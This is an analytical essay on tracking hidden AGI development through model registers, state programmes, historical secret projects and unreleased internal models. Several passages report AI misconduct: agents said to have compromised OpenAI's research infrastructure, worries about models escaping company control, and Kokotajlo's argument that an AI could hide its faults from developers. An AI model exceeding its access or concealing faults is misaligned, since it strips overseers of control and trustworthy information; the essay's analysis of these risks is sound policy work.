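China bases registration on public use rather than compute. Under interim rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes the names of the services and the companies behind them, and had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Officials see much more than this, including how the developer chose its training data and how the model responds to sensitive questions.

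The list is broad because it includes many modest applications, and it is useful for finding Chinese companies that an English-language search would miss. It gives little indication of which companies are close to the frontier. The rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a military laboratory, or a company testing a powerful model on its own staff, would have no reason to appear.

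### California and New York

California's law, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and restores part of the federal duty. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. All of them must publish a report when they release a new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

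SB 53 is unusual in dealing directly with internal use. A large developer's plan must cover the risks from models it uses only within the company, such as a model escaping the company's control. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months, though it can propose a different schedule. This is probably the closest thing in force to a register of unreleased models, but the law doesn't require the summary to list the models with their dates and compute.

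The public does not see the summaries, because the law exempts them from public records requests. Companies can also remove trade secrets and information sensitive to national security from what they publish, though they must explain why in general terms. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, so it could not require a contractor to disclose a classified programme.

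The revenue test leaves another gap. A stealth start-up with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell would escape the duties on internal use, however much compute it had. The test spares small firms paperwork, but developers training models at this scale are hardly small, and a test based on spending would have worked better.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law and, after amendments that brought the two closer, has the same thresholds for compute and revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, including those on internal use. Large developers must also file a statement with the office identifying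 themselves and their owners, so the law will create a register of organisations as well as of risks.

These state laws may not last in their present form. According to *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, President Trump signed an order in December 2025 to counter state regulation of AI, and in March 2026 published recommendations for a single federal approach. If Congress overrides the state laws without requiring reporting itself, the remaining American registers will be voluntary.

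### Voluntary disclosure in Washington

The federal government still wants to see models early. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites companies to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Models are covered based on their ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks, as measured by classified tests, rather than the compute used to train them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or officials define the covered models too narrowly.

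Measuring ability directly is sensible because compute is only a rough proxy for danger. But officials must have a model to test it, so this trigger cannot reveal models they have never heard of. The review also takes place shortly before release, and a model that a company keeps for its own use would have no release to prompt a review.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Its name overstates its contents, since "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms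 as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

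Nothing described in these accounts is a register. The auditors may well learn about unreleased models, depending on the access each company gives them, but they will work for companies that are already well known. A seventh company that had not signed the Accord could train a larger model than any of the six signatories without breaching it.

### What each register could reveal

All the legal registers depend mainly on developers declaring themselves. This works fairly well for large companies with lawyers and reputations to protect, which will usually report a model if the law clearly requires it. Developers running a covert project are already breaking one rule and will not report themselves. A reporting duty can still help indirectly, because it gives employees a specific violation to report. SB 53 protects some employees who do so.

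The table assumes that developers of the other kinds obey the law. "Officials" means that the information would reach a government but not the public.

| Register | Stealth company | Unreleased model | Classified programme | Covert project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's database | Only after it publishes something | Only if announced or leaked | No, unless leaked | No, unless exposed |
| US reporting duty, 2023 (revoked 2025) | Officials, above the threshold | Officials, including planned training | Perhaps, if a contractor trained the model | Unlikely, except through a cloud supplier |
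| EU list | Only if it plans to enter the EU market | Only if meant for the EU market | No, exempt | No |
| China's filings | Only when it launches a public service | No | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | Rarely, because of the revenue test | Officials, through summaries of risk | Unlikely | Only through a whistleblower |
| New York's RAISE Act (due January 2027) | Rarely, because of the revenue test | Officials, through reports on internal use | Unlikely | Unlikely |
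| US pre-release review, June 2026 | Only if it volunteers | Officials, shortly before release, if the developer volunteers | No | No |
| White House Accord | No, six known companies only | Perhaps to auditors | No | No |

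## Government programmes: what is proposed, suspected and known

Most of the laws that make developers report their models exempt military work or do not cover classified contracts. Anyone investigating whether a state is building AGI must therefore rely on other evidence, such as budgets, research papers and the history of earlier secret programmes. The 2020 survey found no military pursuing AGI for strategic purposes, but it searched only public sources. In the same year, two researchers asked what would make a government want to build AGI.

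### When would a state sprint?

Levin and Maas (2020) asked in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* how anyone could tell that AGI was close enough for a state to reach it with a crash programme. They proposed looking at the problem's "surface area", meaning how easily it divides into parts that many people can work on at once. If the United States had spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists could list the remaining problems, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosive charges, and give each one to a separate team.

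Levin and Maas call the period when money can buy rapid progress a "runway", and a state programme that exploits it a "sprint". The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4% of American GDP at their peak, equivalent to some $80 billion a year in 2020, while the Large Hadron Collider cost about $475 million a year to build. Levin and Maas thought a sprint would need 10 to 100 times the resources of existing AGI projects, which only a few rich states could afford.

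They worried that government policy could change suddenly. States have little reason to race while AGI looks distant. But once a government believes it could build AGI quickly, it will suspect that its rivals have reached the same conclusion, and it may start early in case they already have.

In 2020, Levin and Maas thought the runway probably still lay ahead. They took seriously the possibility that it had already begun, because scaling up systems like GPT-3 might be enough to reach AGI. They also thought there might be no runway at all, if one last discovery suddenly made AGI cheap.

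They doubted that any state had begun a secret sprint. No AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion and could have afforded that much. A secret American or Chinese programme should also have started persistent rumours, and they knew of no credible ones. This is a good argument against a programme the size of the Manhattan Project, which would have had to hire a noticeable share of a fairly small and talkative field, but a much weaker one against a team of 30.

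A government sprint towards AGI would also show only how near that government believed AGI to be. DARPA spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which pursued something close to AGI, and DARPA badly misjudged how near that goal was.

To judge how close the runway was, Levin and Maas proposed watching for six signals:

- a clear list of sub-problems that would add up to AGI
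- a known relationship between resources and results
- progress that depends more on equipment than on rare talent
- several approaches that teams can try in parallel
- quick feedback from experiments
- unusual behaviour by laboratories and governments, such as a sudden demand for much larger budgets

Several of these signals are now present. Developers of language models have studied closely how performance improves with computing power, and they spend enormous sums on equipment. But vast spending on AI is no longer much of a clue that a government is behind it. Levin and Maas assumed that only a state could afford a sprint, and companies are now sprinting in public. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced that they intended to invest $500 billion in the Stargate data centres over four years, an average of $125 billion a year, which is well above the benchmark for a state.

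### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made funding a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI the top of its 32 recommendations, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The commission wanted Congress to allow multiyear contracts with AI companies and the Pentagon to give the project a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill its orders before others.

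Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that it was "critical for the United States to be the first mover". Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reports that the commission considered the United States and China "neck and neck" in critical technologies overall. The commission also pointed to both state-led and apparently private AGI efforts in China.

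Critics replied that the commission had shown little evidence that Beijing was racing to AGI. The objection is serious because an American crash programme could persuade China to start the race that the programme was meant to win. The commission's defenders could answer that if the United States waits for clear evidence of a secret programme, that programme may succeed first. Both arguments depend on how well the United States can see what China is doing.

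Others object on safety grounds. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four ways governments might respond to advanced AI, and rate a US national project as high-risk for war, loss of control over AI and permanent authoritarian rule. They see some advantages, since one central project could impose safeguards and limit the spread of dangerous models. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects AI to cause human extinction by default. Someone who thinks AI will be easier to control would rate the project less harshly, but could still worry about a race.

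A highly secure government project might also be hard to staff. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. The top level is meant to withstand the world's best spy agencies, which can put more than 1,000 people on an operation. A project facing such opponents would have to vet its staff closely, but by some measures nearly half of the top AI researchers come from China, and many of them might be impossible to vet fully. Engineers might also prefer working at a start-up to working in a fenced compound in North Dakota. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, thinks this exaggerates the difficulty because only the small groups that handle the most sensitive parts of a model would need to work in isolation.

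A government might work through private companies instead of building a compound. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the Defense Production Act might let the US president direct so much computing power to one project that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would give the government something close to control without formally nationalising any company, though lawyers disagree about whether the Act allows it. Levin and Maas had also suggested that a sprint could consist of secret support for private companies. In either case, a catalogue might list the companies correctly but miss the government's project within them.

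Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project would be wise, but recommends that any project have protected channels for staff who disagree and a board that can block new training runs. Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends a division that tracks rivals' progress, partly so that the project's leaders know whether they need to hurry.

In one of Barnett and Scher's scenarios, states restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that gets too far ahead. They think this could work only if each side had a good view of the other's projects. One well-hidden project would undermine the arrangement. A national programme's security would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals but weak enough to let in foreign spies.

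### What governments have done

By December 2026 no government had announced an AGI programme on the scale that the commission wanted. The closest American project in spirit is the Genesis Mission, a large programme that President Trump launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. It directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data with AI models to speed up research, but building AGI is not its stated aim.

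The US government has mostly bought private models and tried to influence when companies release them. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

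The government's dealings with Anthropic provide some evidence about what it has in secret. In 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview in its red teams, which attack systems to find their weaknesses. According to an official cited by Defense One (2026), the teams then lost access because their authority to use the model came from an Anthropic programme for selected outsiders. A later Defense One (2026) article reported that by August the NSA was pushing to adopt AI faster.

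An agency with an equally good model of its own would have had less reason to want Anthropic's, so a secret American model far ahead of the companies' models is less likely, at least at the NSA. But this doesn't rule one out, because the red teams might not have had clearance to know about a classified model elsewhere in the government.

### Following Chinese work from open sources

Chinese institutes publish a great deal, and much of what Western analysts know about the institutes comes from these publications. The best-known analyses of them come from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). William Hannas, one of its leading analysts, previously oversaw the CIA's open-source work on Chinese science, according to The Washington Times (2025).

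An analyst can start with policy documents, which show what the state wants to fund, and then look for institutes that have adopted those goals. The institutes' research papers show which methods they are trying and who works with whom, and their staff pages show where the scientists trained. Procurement notices record what organisations buy. *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 CSET study, examined public contracts from the Chinese military and defence companies and found 343 for AI equipment in 2020, mostly for narrow uses such as intelligence analysis and autonomous vehicles.

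The method works best on organisations that want people to know about them. CSET profiled the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded with state backing in 2020, by studying its goals, staff and research. The institute openly aims to build AGI. Its director, Zhu Songchun, used to work at the University of California, Los Angeles and has chosen not to pursue very large language models.

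Other state-funded institutes are trying alternatives to large language models. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), in *Wuhan’s AI Development*, describe an effort to reach AGI through AI systems that learn from real surroundings and have built-in values chosen by the Communist Party. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, collect Chinese scientists' doubts that language models can lead to general AI. A Western analyst who counted only large language models would miss most of this work.

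Counting papers gives a rough idea of the overall effort. CSET found 850 Chinese papers related to AGI from 2018 to 2022, according to thinktank.pk (2023). The count shows that many Chinese researchers were interested in the subject, but it doesn't measure the quality of their work, and one paper from the right laboratory could matter more than all the others.

Analysts draw different conclusions from the same public record. Some argue that Beijing mainly wants to spread useful AI through the economy and has little interest in AGI. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* compares policy documents with what companies do and concludes that Beijing is pursuing both. The state builds computing centres and funds research, while companies such as Alibaba turn the results into products. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and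 superintelligence the ultimate goal. But executives elsewhere say similar things, and a government can support a company for reasons unrelated to its chief executive's ambitions.

A more basic limit of open sources is that secret contracts and classified papers don't appear in public databases. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* presents its methods as useful against "hard targets" in foreign languages. These targets are difficult partly because they require translation and patience, but neither helps when a document is unpublished. Institutes that compete for state money also have a reason to exaggerate, so a bold plan on a website may reflect very little actual work.

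Analysts can look for gaps in the record, such as scientists who suddenly stop publishing. Suppose 100 researchers in a field stop each year for ordinary reasons, such as retiring or joining a company. If a secret programme recruits another 20, only one in six of the researchers who stopped works for it. A whole group stopping at once would be more suspicious, but it would look much the same if a private company had decided to protect its trade secrets.

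Publishing research based on Chinese data can also make that data harder to get. In 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American think-tank studies using such data had helped to prompt Beijing to restrict foreign access to some of its databases.

### How earlier secrets came out

The physicists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would get one first. Germany had begun uranium research in 1939, but in 1942 it decided against an industrial-scale effort. The Allies had no firm proof of this until November 1944, when an American intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg showing that the German physicists had not even built a working reactor. By then the Manhattan Project had passed its peak of about 129,000 workers. The Germans also misjudged the Allies, and in August 1945 several of their leading physicists, interned in England, at first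 refused to believe the news about Hiroshima.

Soviet scientists did better with less information. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young physicist serving in the air force, looked through recent American and British journals and found almost nothing about nuclear fission. The best-known people in the field had stopped publishing. Flyorov concluded that their work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. He was right, but Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on plans for a bomb. They and their colleagues in America later supplied about 10,000 pages of technical material, while the Manhattan Project stayed well hidden from Germany and most of Congress.

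Flyorov's inference worked because physicists had been publishing constantly on fission, which was a new and exciting subject. The same inference is much weaker for AI today because leading companies already withhold their methods for commercial reasons, so there is less publication for a state to interrupt.

In 1970 James Ellis, who worked at Britain's signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ, showed that two people could in principle communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it in 1973. Academics in the United States published the general idea in 1976, and a year later three others devised RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method and came to protect much of the internet. GCHQ kept its work secret for 24 years, until 1997, although its lead over the academics lasted only about four years.

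Outsiders had no realistic way of discovering what Cocks had done, but they solved the problem themselves. There were no factories to photograph, and only a handful of people knew. If a state secretly found an important new way to train AI, outsiders might likewise find it independently.

The Soviet biological weapons programme was enormous by comparison, with tens of thousands of staff, but it survived for years under a treaty that had no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some distinguished Western scientists found this plausible. The West learned how big the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, about 15 years after Biopreparat began. Foreign governments had known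 about some of the buildings but needed an insider to explain what the buildings were for.

A large programme in a closed state can therefore stay hidden, although its size means that more people could defect. Its physical signs help to expose it only if someone interprets them correctly, and the same is true of satellite pictures of data centres.

### The secrets nobody knows about

The history of secret programmes, like the 2020 survey's estimate of hidden start-ups, is based only on those that became known. It leaves out programmes that nobody has exposed, so it understates the average length of secrecy.

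A simple example shows how large this bias can be. Suppose many secret programmes begin in the same year and each has a 5% chance of exposure in every year that follows. On average, they will stay secret for 20 years. After 20 years, about 64% of them will have been exposed, after an average of only about nine years of secrecy. A historian who relied on those cases would underestimate the true average by more than half, even with accurate information about each one.

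The bias also affects judgements about size. Big programmes have more staff who might defect and more waste to dispose of, so small programmes are probably under-represented. GCHQ's work is in the record because GCHQ chose to disclose it.

Historians tend to remember mistaken suspicions that had major consequences. They remember the suspected German bomb because of what the Allies built in response, and Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction because of the 2003 war. Most false alarms end with an analyst closing a file, so four or five famous cases can't show how often governments are wrong about one another. They do show that outsiders can overestimate a rival as badly as they underestimate one, which matters when somebody proposes a crash programme based on a suspicion.

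### DeepSeek was not hiding

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a freely downloadable model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a single day. Hannas, Chang and Chou write that the United States was believed to hold an "uncontested lead" in this kind of model, and that R1 made analysts around the world reconsider China's position.

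DeepSeek had hardly hidden R1. The company had shown a preview in November 2024, and in December it released the underlying model, V3, with a detailed technical report in English that gave the number of chips it had used. People who followed Chinese AI closely already regarded DeepSeek as a strong laboratory, but many investors and officials had assumed that American restrictions on chip exports were keeping China well behind.

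Some observers then made the opposite mistake of treating about $5.6 million, a figure from the V3 report, as the full cost of catching up with OpenAI. The figure covered only V3's official training and left out earlier research and experiments. OpenAI meanwhile suggested that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs. If so, part of the gap had closed because DeepSeek could copy OpenAI's product.

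CSET's work illustrates how easily analysts can focus on the wrong projects. Its paper on Chinese scientists' doubts about language models appeared in the same month as DeepSeek's R1. The doubts were real and the state institutes were trying other approaches, but the system that changed Western opinion was a language model from a private company that had grown out of a hedge fund. To anticipate it, an analyst would have needed to read DeepSeek's papers and take them seriously.

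Better spying would have done little to prevent this surprise, because the company was publishing its results. Since so many people misjudged it anyway, people should be less confident in their judgements about classified programmes.

### A request to stop

In December 2026 it emerged that the US government had been trying to slow some research at American laboratories. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all of the companies paused.

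The public learned about this in stages. On 2 December the NSA called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Eight technology companies backed a faster transition the same day. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, one of the eight, wrote that he had been briefed on "a big deal" but couldn't give all the details (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*).

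Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They did not announce a pause. On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for one (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

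The NSA has long tried to limit open cryptography. In the early 1980s it asked academics to submit their papers for voluntary review before publication, and many agreed. The new request applied at an earlier stage, to the research itself, and concerned companies that could make a discovery that no cryptographer had thought of.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. The strongest evidence for this is that the two companies found weaknesses independently, much as American academics reinvented GCHQ's method. A pause could still be useful if it gave banks and governments a few more months to replace vulnerable systems, and the companies do not expect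 to finish replacing their own until the first half of 2027.

Partial secrecy caused problems of its own. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes how the lack of detail led to rumours that the encryption behind banking was already broken. Foreign intelligence agencies also learned from the announcement that there was something to find, which is a large part of what Flyorov had to work out from silence in the journals.

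VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down, "like a secret regulatory regime". The discussions about encryption had been going on since the summer. At least three companies and two federal bodies knew about them, yet they stayed secret for months in an industry full of gossip and reporters. That weakens the argument Levin and Maas made in 2020 that rumours would soon expose a large secret programme.

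## Unreleased models inside known companies

The unreleased models that found weaknesses in widely used cryptography belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI. Any sensible list of AGI developers would include both companies, but readers would learn nothing from it about those models. Even a complete list of developers could therefore miss the most advanced work in the field.

This is an old problem, since OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it. The problem has become more serious because companies now use their models to help build the next ones.

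### Why keep a finished model?

When a company finishes training a model, it can sell access to the public, limit use to its own staff, or start with staff and release it later. Release brings in money, but it also lets customers discover what the model is bad at, independent researchers publish its test scores, and rivals study it. Most disclosure laws also apply at or near release.

Until recently, a company that trained a model usually earned nothing from it until customers could use it. A model that can do AI research is valuable to the company even before release, because it can write code, run experiments and help build its successor, which may be even better at research. The industry calls this recursive self-improvement. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it expects great benefits from this process but warns that it might increase the risk of people losing control of AI systems.

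If research speeds up, each month of delay before release also hides more progress. If the pace doubles, a six-month delay hides as much progress as a year's delay did before.

### What researchers expected

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers what companies would do with such models. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, and the other five worked at nonprofits, a start-up or large technology firms. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

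According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 respondents expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. In the main text, 20 respondents clearly answered a question about whether companies would release models that can speed up AI research. Ten expected the models to stay internal, four expected a public release, and six gave mixed answers. The two results are hard to reconcile, and "about half" is the safer reading.

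The most common reason for expecting secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that a company would not want to give competitors a tool for catching up. Ten people mentioned the shortage of computing power, since a chip serving customers can't also run experiments. One of them estimated that $100,000 of computing might do AI research that would cost $1 million in salaries. If so, selling that computing would be as attractive as using it for research only if customers paid $1 million for it.

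Those who expected release mostly gave financial reasons. A start-up founder said that laboratories need to raise another $20 billion every year and that "holding a model back is expensive". Seven people thought the government might step in to stop a company from keeping such a system to itself, and one of them imagined the FBI raiding the building.

Several people described a middle course, where a company keeps its best model and sells weaker ones. A doctoral student expected companies to train a large model, never release it, and use it to teach the cheaper models that customers get. This looks like the study's best prediction. In September 2026, OpenAI was selling Astra while crediting its Navier–Stokes proof to a more capable, unreleased model.

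The interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14% accepted. People who already think about self-improving AI were probably more likely to accept. The team also used an AI model, Claude, to sort the answers into the categories that the lower figure is based on.

### What the companies have disclosed

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published three days after Astra's release, that it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

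By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent work for every day they worked themselves. Before June, the agents' combined hours had been lower than the staff's. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

These are measures of activity, and an agent can work for eight hours without making progress. OpenAI acknowledges that they are hard to interpret and that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as they do. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes needed at least one human intervention. The agents also did very little high-level planning.

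The same month, Anthropic said that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*). This figure can't be compared with 3.1 agent-days because the companies measured different things. Accounts of such work by outsiders are scarce. In October, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described one as "a rare look".

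There is also evidence that AI is still poor at some of the hardest parts of research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The human researchers' technique teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved only 15% of its gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This is a good test of originality, but it covers a single invention and leaves out models that Epoch AI could not use.

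On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, giving the public a much better idea of what such a model could do. Retraction Watch reported that the manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it published solutions or progress on roughly 9% of them. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check.

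A mathematical proof is unusually good evidence about a hidden model because readers can check it without trusting the company. But the proofs don't show when OpenAI trained the model, how much computing power the training took, or how good the model is at AI research.

### Kokotajlo's case against secret AGI

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument against this kind of secrecy in an AI Futures Project essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. The essay defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo thought there was a good chance that somebody would train one before 2030.

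Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after first having it. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer, while using the system to automate their research, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down. He compared them to the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who hid it from Congress partly for fear of losing their funding.

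He expected a company to tell the White House about its project even if its leaders had bad motives, because a president who first heard about it from a whistleblower might close it. A president who already knew would be more likely to treat the whistleblower as a traitor.

Under these conditions, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the AI was trustworthy, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks they would probably get it wrong. Some faults in an AI system are easy to notice and fix, but others would lead the system to hide them from its developers. Once the system is more capable than its developers and has access to everything, a single hidden fault of this kind could be catastrophic. He expects hurried, largely automated research to produce at least a few such faults.

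If the system did turn out to be trustworthy, the same small group would control the most powerful technology in the world. They could use it to take over the government or, less dramatically, ask it how to avoid prosecution for risks they had taken earlier. This half of the argument does not depend on Kokotajlo's pessimism about controlling AI, and it gets stronger if the AI reliably does what its owners want.

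Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought, much as in the race model discussed earlier, that announcing progress would make rivals hurry. He changed his mind because he came to believe they were already racing about as hard as they could. He also expected China's government to find out through spying, just as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. And he had underestimated the danger of concentrated power, because he had assumed it was enough for good people to get to AGI first.

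He wants companies' chief executives to promise not to train AGI in secret, and the companies to publish their best internal test scores once they pass a certain level. Companies would also publish their reasons for believing their systems are safe, and let employees criticise those reasons in public. They would not release their models for anyone to download, but at least 10,000 outside researchers could use any model the company was using internally, under heavy monitoring. He estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the safety problem.

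Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that he and five co-authors went further in July 2026, proposing to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by requiring more transparency from the laboratories and spreading power among more companies and countries.

### The case for withholding

Kokotajlo's argument is weakest where it claims that rivals are already racing as hard as they can. After OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In September, several AI executives joined a call to slow the technology down. These events suggest that companies can adjust their pace somewhat depending on what they think others are doing, though they could be small exceptions.

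A company that can speed up its research with an unreleased model has a good argument for not selling it, because its customers would include its rivals' employees. In the race model's two-team example with public capabilities, cutting the leader's advantage from 0.4 to 0.2 would raise the risk of disaster from 60% to 80%. Keeping the company's model unreleased could therefore make everyone safer, if the company uses its lead to take precautions. Kokotajlo's best reply is that nobody outside the company could check whether it did.

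Theft is a more straightforward reason. Distillation, which OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of using, doesn't work on a model that only its developer's staff can use. Giving 10,000 researchers access would make it possible, and if one in 1,000 worked for a rival or a foreign agency, ten people could attempt it. Monitoring would catch some of them, but a careful spy might ask only the kind of questions a safety researcher would ask.

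Some models are also dangerous to release right away. In August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have cyberattack abilities that the company's safety rules class as "critical", and it moved work on the model into more secure facilities. Delaying a release gives defenders time to use the model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything similar.

Theft and misuse are strong reasons for withholding a model but fairly weak ones for hiding that it exists or how capable it is. Thieves do learn where to look from an announcement, though the most capable spies probably know already. The worry about racing is harder to dismiss, because the news alone can make a rival hurry. Kokotajlo's proposal would be better if it were more cautious about disclosing internal test scores than about disclosing evidence about safety.

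### Could a company keep it quiet?

Many people doubt that a company could keep an intelligence explosion secret. They have some good reasons, but each leaves a way out.

Kokotajlo concedes that an AI system would be hard to conceal if it needed to learn from millions of conversations with the public. A company also needs revenue and investors. But it can get the conversations and the money by selling a weaker model, so customers put pressure on it to release something without forcing it to release its best model.

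Foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out about an unreleased model, at least in outline. This weakens the case for secrecy, since the main adversary would know anyway. The agencies' discovery wouldn't help the public, because spy agencies normally keep quiet about anything valuable they learn.

The strongest objection at present is that news of such a model would leak. Hundreds of people at a large AI company would notice that research had suddenly accelerated, and many of them have friends at other companies. Automation could reduce the number of people who need to know, though. A company can record everything an AI agent does, erase its memory and keep it off the internet, none of which it can easily do to an engineer. But agents compromised OpenAI's systems in July, so a company would be unwise to rely on them to keep a secret.

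A leaker would also need to be believed, and "Our AI is now doing most of our research" sounds much like an ordinary press release. Internal messages or records of experiments would be more convincing, but riskier for the employee to take. The whole episode might also last only a few months, about as long as the talks between AI companies and the government over encryption stayed out of the news.

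**Energy.** Large data centres are impossible to hide, but companies have already built many of them to serve customers, and the same chips can run research agents. OpenAI's figures show how little an outsider might notice. In the week after it restricted Astra in August, the computing it allotted to models of that class fell by 59.2%. Its researchers switched to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall, so total computing in the workloads it analysed hardly changed. A much larger switch from customers to research might show up as slower service or tighter usage limits, but high demand for a popular product can cause both.

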